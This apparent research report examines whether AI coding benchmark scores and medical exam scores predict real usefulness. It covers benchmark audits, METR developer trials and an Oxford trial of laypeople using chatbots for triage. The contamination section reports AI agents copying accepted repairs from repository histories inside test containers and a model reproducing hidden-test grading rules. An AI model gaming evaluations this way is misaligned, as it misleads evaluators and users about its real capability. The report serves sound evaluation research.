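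OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, but the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. If even an able programmer could hardly pass them from the description alone, a score much above 84% would suggest that the model had guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

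OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers examined separately. A researcher made the final decisions in the agents' review and judged 200 tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

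The audit found four main kinds of fault. The table gives an example of each, taken from either benchmark.

| Fault | Example | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are too strict | The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the issue never mentions | Lowers them |
| The description leaves out requirements | The issue describes one bug, but the tests also cover two others | Lowers them |
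| The tests check too little | Users should be able to register without an email address, but every test supplies one | Raises them |
| The description is misleading | The instructions ask for one space, but the test expects two | Lowers them |

The email example comes from *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, published the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. The example with the spaces comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

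The two audits of SWE-Bench Pro differ on which fault is most common. The independent audit, which used Claude to analyze the tasks, found that it was lenient tests. In OpenAI's audit, engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and OpenAI's agents did so in 4.1%. The difference may come from how OpenAI chose tasks to examine. Its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and lenient tests produce few failures.

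The best model must have passed many broken tasks to reach its pass rate of 80.3%, or 587 of 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so it passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, as the engineers counted, it passed at least 105. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes. For the rest, the model must have inferred requirements from the surrounding code, guessed them, or memorized the answer.

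The choice of tasks may explain why OpenAI's results also seem to conflict with METR's check, in which the tests wrongly failed valid patches on only one of 27 tasks. METR drew its tasks from three projects and did not choose them at random, while OpenAI deliberately examined tasks that models had failed. Strict tests probably distort results most on the hardest tasks, which are also the ones that separate the best models from each other.

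### Contamination and copied answers

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in the model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its issues, fixes and tests have been public on GitHub for years.

One of its tasks concerns a login function in Django that queried the database even when the username was missing. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the task's identification number and a fragment of the issue. The model named the right file and function and reproduced the exact condition that the programmers had added. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also recalled repairs to other tasks in detail. In another case, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a setting that Django introduced in a later version. The issue didn't ask for this setting, but the hidden tests required it. Memory can therefore help a model pass tests that unfairly require something the issue doesn't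 mention.

A model that remembers a repair might have solved the problem without remembering it. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much models rely on familiarity by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what the program did. The scores of four models on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, with renaming causing the largest drop. Because the disguise might have made the code harder to read, the researchers also applied it to tasks that were newer than the models. Pass rates on those tasks held up, although the agents needed more steps. Familiarity with the projects seems to account for a noticeable but fairly small part of these models' scores.

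The problem has continued with newer benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that two recent models lost 13.3 and 15.8 points when researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks. One of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also produced grading rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden tests on 14.3% of the tasks it attempted. Its predecessor did so on 1.6%. In a music task that gave no vocal ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checked.

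Agents can also find the answer during the test. SWE-Bench Pro's containers included each project's full version history, which contained the accepted repair, and some agents copied the repair from there. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, found such copying in a substantial minority of the passes by two Claude models, and that most other models did not do it. Copying doesn't help a user with a new bug, because no accepted repair exists yet.

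Testers have begun to account for solutions that models may have memorized or looked up. Anthropic screens SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorization and leaves the suspicious ones out of its main scores, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026). On its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition gives a score of zero to runs that consult sources containing the solution.

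### Which kinds of transfer these faults damage

The gap between passing tests and meeting project standards distorts absolute scores most. METR's gap of 24 points is large compared with its standard error and appeared in all three projects. Overly strict tests have the opposite effect because they reject acceptable patches. A benchmark's overall error therefore depends on its mix of faults, and no fixed correction can convert a test score into the share of patches that are acceptable.

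A fault in a benchmark distorts rankings when it affects some models more than others. In June 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index with Datacurve's benchmark because some models had copied solutions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's agent Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. The index has since changed again and now combines FrontierCode with two other benchmarks and uses no version of SWE-bench, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. Weak tests can also change rankings when no model cheats. In *PatchBench*, an agent with GPT-5 stopped the original attack far more often than one with Gemini 3.5 Flash (96.2% against 77.9%), but solved slightly fewer tasks under the full checks (42.3% against 44.1%).

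Still, large differences between models often remain under stricter grading. In Cognition's October comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led both versions of FrontierCode, though the order below them changed. A buyer can reasonably trust a wide lead on several benchmarks, but not a two- or three-point lead on one.

The distortion of measured progress is harder to estimate. METR's evidence that acceptance rose more slowly than scores is weak. Contamination and copying are stronger reasons for doubt, because both can raise scores over time without models getting better at fixing new bugs. They probably account for some of the 57-point rise on SWE-Bench Pro, but the audits don't show how much. None of these studies compares developers who have AI with developers who don't, so they don't show how much AI helps. METR did make that comparison in separate trials of working speed.

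Researchers could find and measure these faults because coding tasks can be rerun and inspected. METR took stored patches from earlier test runs and showed them to maintainers months later. OpenAI ran a model 64 times on the same tasks to choose which ones to audit, and its engineers could compare each hidden test with the issue it was meant to check. Chen and colleagues disguised projects by removing familiar names while keeping the same bug. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes fixing problems in the software that runs the tests and then evaluating models again. With the appendicitis vignette, a researcher can reread the answer key and rerun the model, but cannot repeat what happened to the student that night.

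## Have higher coding scores been followed by more useful work?

AI-written code can be good enough for a maintainer to merge and still save no time, because a developer has to write the request, wait for the answer and check it. METR has run two trials that measure how long developers take with and without AI. The first took place about a year before its study with maintainers.

### METR's first trial

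Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues to work on, 246 in all, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. Those who could mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported how long each issue took, including any changes that reviewers requested, and METR estimated the effect of AI as:

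change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed) − 1

Issues took an estimated 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. This estimate corrects for the slightly harder issues that the AI group happened to get. A plain comparison of average times gives an increase of 34%.

Developers and experts generally expected the opposite. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed the saving had been 20%. Economics experts predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. Developers' impressions of how much AI helps them are therefore weak evidence, even when they have just done the work.

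Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on issues they already knew well, and developers reported that the AI did not use unwritten knowledge about the project.

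Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified is consistent with the slowdown because the benchmark tests the model alone. A model that gets most repairs right may not help an expert who could make all of them and must find the wrong ones. Test scores also overstated how complete the model's patches were. METR (2025) had an agent using this model work on issues from several of the trial's projects, and the agent passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them (±19 points). None of the patches that METR then reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

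Inexperience with the tools might explain part of the slowdown. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) notes that 56% of the developers had never used Cursor, and the only one with more than 50 hours of practice got faster. Nate Rush, one of the trial's researchers, replied that earlier studies had found speedups among developers with no more experience. He added that heavy AI users might become worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, but their trial can't rule out skills that take hundreds of hours to learn.

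### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. In the results, published in February 2026, returning developers took 18% less time with AI (−38% to +9%), and new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%) (METR, 2026).

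Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. The change since the first trial is more informative. The interval for returning developers overlaps the first trial's only between +2% and +9%, which suggests that AI had become more useful to them. However, the ten who returned may not be typical of the original 16.

METR thinks these figures understate the benefit because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours.

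A trial can miss a large time saving if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Other problems affected the measurements. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Some also said that the quality of the finished work, or the amount of documentation or tests, depended on whether they could use AI, so the recorded times weren't always for equivalent work. METR concludes that developers were probably faster with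 AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much faster.

### More merged code at Microsoft

Larger studies don't have to persuade people to give up AI, because they observe what people already do. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The researchers used engineers' earlier output, and colleagues who never used the tools, to estimate how many pull requests engineers using either tool in the second week of January 2026 would have merged without the tools. Through the end of April, the users merged 24% more than estimated (14.5% to 33.7%).

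As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation as if the tools had arrived in October 2025. They found a change of −1.1%, close to the zero expected from a sound method when nothing has happened. The increase showed no clear sign of fading. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects, which found that gains in code output disappeared by the third month.

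However, engineers chose whether to use the tools, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the method didn't account for. The researchers also work for a company that sells AI tools. Microsoft's engineers already had other versions of Copilot, so the 24% gain is over older AI assistance, while METR's trials compare AI with no AI.

The Microsoft result is close in size to METR's estimate for returning developers. Someone who needs 18% less time per task can finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours (1 / 0.82 = 1.22). But the two measures aren't equivalent, because a developer can merge more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this by having developers define each task before random assignment.

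More merged code can also create work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes automatically recorded data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. These data don't show that AI caused the bugs, but whatever the cause, a count of merged pull requests would miss the problems they create.

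### Who wrote the code, and who accepted it

AI companies often report how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic stated in its October 2026 filing to go public that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed to its codebase in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). *Vibe Coding* reports that the AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from just over a quarter in late 2024 to 75% in 2026, and that engineers approved all of the AI-generated code.

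These figures are good evidence that companies trust AI with real work, but they don't measure how much more work gets done. Suppose a developer spends ten hours of a 40-hour week writing code. If AI does 90% of that writing instantly, the same work takes 31 hours, which leaves room for 29% more output. If the developer then spends five extra hours checking the AI's code, the gain falls to 11%. The amount of code written doesn't measure useful output either. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, even though they worked more slowly.

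The share of code written by AI also may not show how much work people still do. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The laboratory found no significant speedup in its own AI progress. But in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Neither statement is based on a comparison with similar work done without AI.

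In an 11-week outside assessment of Anthropic's progress, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR adds in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even a 2.9-fold increase in pace is far below a 45-fold increase in code. The estimate also relies on benchmark scores to measure progress, so it can't show whether higher scores lead to more useful work.

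OpenAI's figures are closer to a success rate in real use, because they concern tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the following estimates:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

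These gains are similar in size to the 20-point rise on FrontierCode between June and October, although the tasks and periods differ. Agents' success also varied widely by kind of work. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI does not claim that its research has sped up as much as its agents have improved. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as code written and experiments run, because research has many other bottlenecks. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that researchers' computing power grew at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how many of the extra experiments resulted from the agents.

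Anyone can check acceptance rates in public projects, such as the 71% in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*. Private companies also report merged work. According to *Vibe Coding*, agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week without any human-written code. But a merge rate doesn't include the hours people spent on instructions and review, or how long they would have needed to write the code themselves. It can also stay flat as agents improve if developers start giving them harder tasks.

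### How well did the scores predict the gains?

The table lists the measured effects of AI alongside coding scores from about the same time. The first score is from the original SWE-bench and the others are from SWE-bench Verified, so part of the jump between the first two rows is due to the change of test.

| Work | Measured effect of AI | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a basic web server (published 2023) | 56% speedup | 1.96% (Claude 2) |
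| Experts on their own projects, February to June 2025 | 19% more time | 62.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| METR's follow-up, from August 2025 | 18% less time (returning), 4% less (new) | 74.9% to 80.9% (best model) |
| Microsoft engineers, January to April 2026 | 24% more merged pull requests | about 81% (best model) |

Rising scores predicted the direction of change in AI's usefulness fairly well. Between the second and third rows, models improved on the benchmark and experienced developers probably went from losing time to saving it. But a score at any one time was a poor guide to whether AI would help, because the kind of task and the developer's skill mattered more. In the web-server experiment, which Becker and colleagues cite, AI helped a lot because the task was short, simple and similar to code in the models' training data, even though models could then solve almost none of SWE-bench.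 Two years later, far better models slowed down experts working on projects they knew thoroughly.

The scores predicted the size of the gains much less well. Between the first METR trial and the second, the best-known coding score rose by roughly 13 to 19 points, while returning developers went from taking an estimated 19% more time with AI to taking 18% less. Developers new to the study, using tools from the same period as the second trial, took only an estimated 4% less time. Developers also moved from assistants inside an editor to agents that work on their own, so some of the improvement may have come from better tools and more practice. Hua also found that higher-scoring coding models did not get more work done.

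Models were already passing more than half of SWE-bench Verified in early 2025, but METR's trials showed the first signs of a benefit to experienced developers on mature projects only in data collected after August. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three earlier field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with AI, and the less experienced among them gained the most. Forecasts based on scores alone would therefore have overestimated the benefit to experts in 2025 and underestimated the earlier benefit to less experienced developers.

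None of these comparisons covers the models of autumn 2026, and new trials are becoming harder to run because fewer developers agree to work without AI. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or going back to fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part.

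## What happened when members of the public used models that know medicine?

For medical advice to the public, the closest equivalent to METR's trials with developers is a randomized trial led by researchers at the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having certain symptoms and decide what to do about them. The researchers also tested the models on the same cases without participants, to measure how much performance dropped when people used them.

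Many people ask chatbots about their own health. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey in which 41% of those who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. It also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which were about the user's own symptoms or condition.

### How the Oxford trial worked

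Three doctors wrote ten vignettes and revised them until they agreed on the best level of care for each, choosing from five options: care at home, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. The cases ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. Their combined lists became the answer key for conditions.

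The vignettes mixed the symptoms with irrelevant details about daily life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered. In one, the participant played a 20-year-old engineering student who got a sudden, severe headache at the cinema.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the web before it replies. The control group could use any method they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each participant handled up to two cases, which gave 600 answers per group. For each case, participants chose a disposition and named every condition they thought relevant. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

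The researchers tested the models alone by giving each one the full vignettes and the same two questions, and collected 60 replies per case. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%.

| | Model alone: names a relevant condition | Model in conversation: mentions one | Participants: relevant conditions per answer (95% interval) | Model alone: right disposition |
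|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 | 55.5% |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55–0.67 | – |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also better at naming the more serious "red flag" conditions.

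The chatbot groups did not measurably differ from the control group in how well they decided where to go for care. Participants chose correctly 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. On the project's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment, but that is true only of identifying the condition.

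Differences between the models also mostly disappeared when people used them. Working alone, GPT-4o chose the right disposition 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3. But the reported test statistics imply that people using either model were within about two points of the control group, so they gained little or nothing from using the better one. Llama 3 scored highest at identifying relevant conditions on its own, and Command R+ mentioned one most often in conversation, but Command R+'s users named the fewest. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, but a buyer still could not have predicted from the models' scores alone which one would help people most.

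Participants didn't necessarily notice that the chatbots hadn't helped them. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes. The developers in METR's study had similarly misjudged how much AI helped them.

### Where the conversations went wrong

When given the full vignette, the models named a relevant condition 91% to 99% of the time. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one only 66% to 73% of the time. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers about half as often as the models had mentioned one in conversation.

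To understand the first drop, Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One user given the gallstones case never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although all three details could have helped identify gallstones. Doctors ask about such things because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

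People who described the same case in similar words could get completely different advice. Two people given the brain hemorrhage case told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A sudden onset is an important sign of bleeding around the brain. But even without that detail, a severe headache with a stiff neck can mean meningitis, so the advice to rest was dangerous, and GPT-4o could have asked how the headache began.

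The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing information. In two of the 30 conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one reply, a model advised a participant in the UK to call an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line.

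Some users narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Others recovered from a model's mistake. In a case of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the user redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion.

Part of the first drop may also come from participants asking different questions than the researchers did. When the researchers tested the models alone, they asked directly for the relevant conditions. A participant who asks only what to do may get sensible advice that doesn't name any condition.

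The second drop came when participants had to choose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. They therefore did only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

A reply can also put the right advice where the user is unlikely to notice it. In an example from *CARE-Bench*, a user writes only "I feel dizzy." The best response is to ask a specific question, but the model asks it at the end of a long answer, which a dizzy person may not finish reading.

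### Did exam scores predict the results?

MedQA, the most widely used benchmark of medical knowledge, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The questions give all the necessary information at the start. A model that does well on MedQA has shown that it can recognize the right answer when given a complete, professionally written description.

Bean and colleagues tested whether MedQA would have predicted their results. They selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions from the doctors' lists, ranging from six for the tinnitus case to 40 each for pneumonia and anemia. For each of the 30 combinations of model and case, they compared the model's exam score with the accuracy of the people who used that model on that case.

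The models' exam scores were higher than users' accuracy on conditions in all 30 comparisons, and on dispositions in 26 of 30. The models usually scored at least 60%, the approximate passing score for human candidates. But exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, and in several cases models scored above 80% while users' accuracy was below 20%. Tests in which another language model played the patient did not reliably predict real users' results either.

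The comparison's design probably explains some of the missing correlation. There were only six tinnitus questions, so one wrong answer changes the score by 17 points. A question that mentions pneumonia may be about how to treat it, whereas the participants had to recognize it. These problems make the exam scores less precise, but they don't explain why the scores were consistently higher than the users' results.

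The comparison mainly shows that MedQA could not predict which cases people would handle well. It doesn't show whether models with higher MedQA scores help people more, because the trial had only three models, too few to test this. The evidence against using MedQA to estimate how well people will do with a model is therefore much stronger than the evidence against using it to rank models.

### How much of the gap comes from each assumption?

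This is the trial that Raman and colleagues used to divide the gap between task assumptions and outcome assumptions. They started with the models' 95% accuracy on conditions and made the test more like real use one step at a time:

1. They replaced the doctors' descriptions with messages written by patients, still with only one message per case. Accuracy fell from 95% to 83%, so they attributed 12 points to the difference in wording.
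2. They compared these single messages with conversations of several turns. Accuracy fell from 83% to 64%, a further 19 points.
3. They compared the result with the trial's participants, who named a relevant condition 34% of the time. They attributed the remaining 30 points to outcome assumptions, such as the assumption that people adopt the model's answer.

The first two steps concern task assumptions and add up to 31 points, about half of the gap.

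The second step is puzzling because a longer conversation lets the user add missing symptoms and lets the model ask about them. If a conversation counts as correct whenever the model mentions a relevant condition, a correct first reply can't be marked wrong because of later turns. Some of the 19 points may therefore come from differences in how the two tests prompted or scored the models.

The 64% figure is also lower than the trial's own. Bean and colleagues found that the models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of 69% of conversations. With the 69% figure, task assumptions account for 26 points, leaving 35.

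The order of the steps matters even more. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the separate contributions of wording and conversation depend on which comes first, but they state that the total of the two, the contribution of task assumptions, does not depend on the order. This is true only if the wording and conversation steps both come before the step in which people choose their answers.

Suppose that step came first, and participants read the models' replies to the doctors' complete descriptions. In the original order, participants were about 53% as accurate as the models (34 / 64). If that ratio held, accuracy would fall from 95% to about 50%, so people's choices would account for 45 points of the drop, and wording and conversation for only 16.

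| How the gap of 61 points is split | Task assumptions | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Raman and colleagues' figures | 31 | 30 |
| The trial's own count of mentions (69%) | 26 | 35 |
| People's choices first (hypothetical) | 16 | 45 |

Raman and colleagues subtracted what they could explain and labeled the rest outcome assumptions, which they did not measure separately. The remainder therefore also includes problems that a researcher could find in the conversations, such as a model listing a correct condition among several wrong ones without making clear which is most likely. A benchmark could penalize such replies without any data on what people did next.

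Nobody in the trial was ill, so it also couldn't measure whether participants would really have gone to the hospital, only what they wrote down. A student with appendicitis who got correct advice, agreed with it and still stayed home would count as a success.

The gap is much smaller for dispositions, the decisions that determine what care a patient gets. Raman and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 56% for the models alone to 44% for participants using them, but they do not split the errors by source. The models alone were wrong in 44% of cases, and participants' use of them added only about 12 points to that error rate. For Llama 3, the difference was not statistically significant. An ordinary test of the models on vignettes would therefore have revealed most of the errors about where to seek care.

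The scoring of conditions may also exaggerate that gap. Wrong suggestions carried no penalty, so a model that listed many conditions was more likely to include a correct one, while participants named only one or two. People can also seek the right care without identifying the condition, such as by going to the emergency department for a severe headache without knowing that it might be a brain hemorrhage.

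Raman and colleagues describe their analysis as an illustration and warn that the numbers may not apply elsewhere. The trial supports the claim that both kinds of assumption matter, at least for identifying conditions, but it doesn't support an exact half-and-half split between them.

### Would real patients do better?

The participants earned £2.25 each for acting out illnesses they didn't have, and acting could have made the results either worse or better than in real use. A person who is really in pain has a stronger reason to read the model's answers carefully and can answer questions that a vignette doesn't cover. But real patients may be frightened, and they have to notice and describe their own symptoms. The participants had a clear written vignette and still left things out.

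Records of real conversations suggest that people also leave out details when they aren't acting. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 real conversations in which people asked chatbots about health. They found that some users left out context and some asked leading questions, which can encourage a model to agree with the user. The conversations averaged just over two user messages each, about 25,000 in total, so many gave the model few chances to ask for missing details. These data can't show how often users made the right decision, because nobody recorded what was wrong with them or what they did.

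The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and none of the three models was the newer kind that reasons at length before replying. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them will do better too. One of the trial's researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

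The comparison with online search is also out of date. Few participants in the control group would have seen AI-generated summaries above their search results, because these were still in limited use in 2024. As with METR's developers, it is becoming harder to set up a control group that doesn't use AI.

### Has the gap narrowed?

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports another trial, which tested what people do with advice when someone else has described the symptoms. The researchers recruited 600 people in Germany in March 2024 and used 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Each participant read one description and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app designed to assess symptoms, and chose again. The researchers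 had entered the symptoms beforehand, so participants could not leave anything out.

ChatGPT's advice made no difference overall, with 54.8% of participants choosing correctly before they saw it and 54.2% afterward. Ada's advice raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, about six points below the app's own accuracy of 70% (19 of the 27 cases). People can therefore benefit from automated advice, at least when they don't have to describe the symptoms themselves.

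The difference came mainly from cases in which self-care was enough. Participants recognized 13.1% of these before they saw Ada's advice and 36.9% afterward. With ChatGPT, the figure fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. In separate interviews, Kopka and colleagues found that some people chose more urgent care because they felt overwhelmed by too much information or by advice that contradicted their own view. In the Oxford trial, by contrast, chatbot users tended to underestimate urgency. The two studies used different cases, instructions and answer options, so neither establishes that chatbots generally make people too cautious or too relaxed.

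A much larger trial in China used newer models. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists an enrollment of 6,360 participants. The trial (NCT07250516) ran from April to July 2025. Participants read one of 48 vignettes, named up to three possible causes and chose how soon to seek care. They then consulted either a search engine or DeepSeek (v3 or the reasoning model r1) and answered again. The researchers also gave the vignettes to four models alone and to 33 physicians, according to the trial record on Syfrah (2025).

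This design could show whether DeepSeek improved people's first answers more than a search did, and how close their answers came to the model's own. But the record contains no results. The researchers also excluded anyone in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six minutes, while the cutoff for the search group was three. This could favor DeepSeek, because its group may contain fewer people who read the advice in a hurry.

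In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, without human users. They presented 60 vignettes under 16 conditions each, for a total of 960 replies. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly, but for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. *CARE-Bench* reports that the tool also recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home. In early 2026, a widely used product thus still had difficulty judging how urgently patients needed care, even when users' behavior was not a factor.

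Studies with real patients are more encouraging, but they don't measure the same gap. In an October 2026 study, 98 patients at a clinic in Boston talked to Google's medical chatbot AMIE up to five days before an appointment. Its suggested diagnoses matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, but up to six conversations needed a correction or an addition from them. Google's parent company funded the study, which did not compare these patients with others who hadn't used AMIE, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The patients had also already decided to see a doctor, the decision that participants in the Oxford trial found difficult.

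Cotte and colleagues examined what users of an AI symptom-assessment platform intended to do and what care they actually sought. They found that the platform reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care, according to a summary on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine (Xi, 2026). Like the result for Ada, this is evidence for a tool built to assess symptoms and may not apply to a general chatbot.

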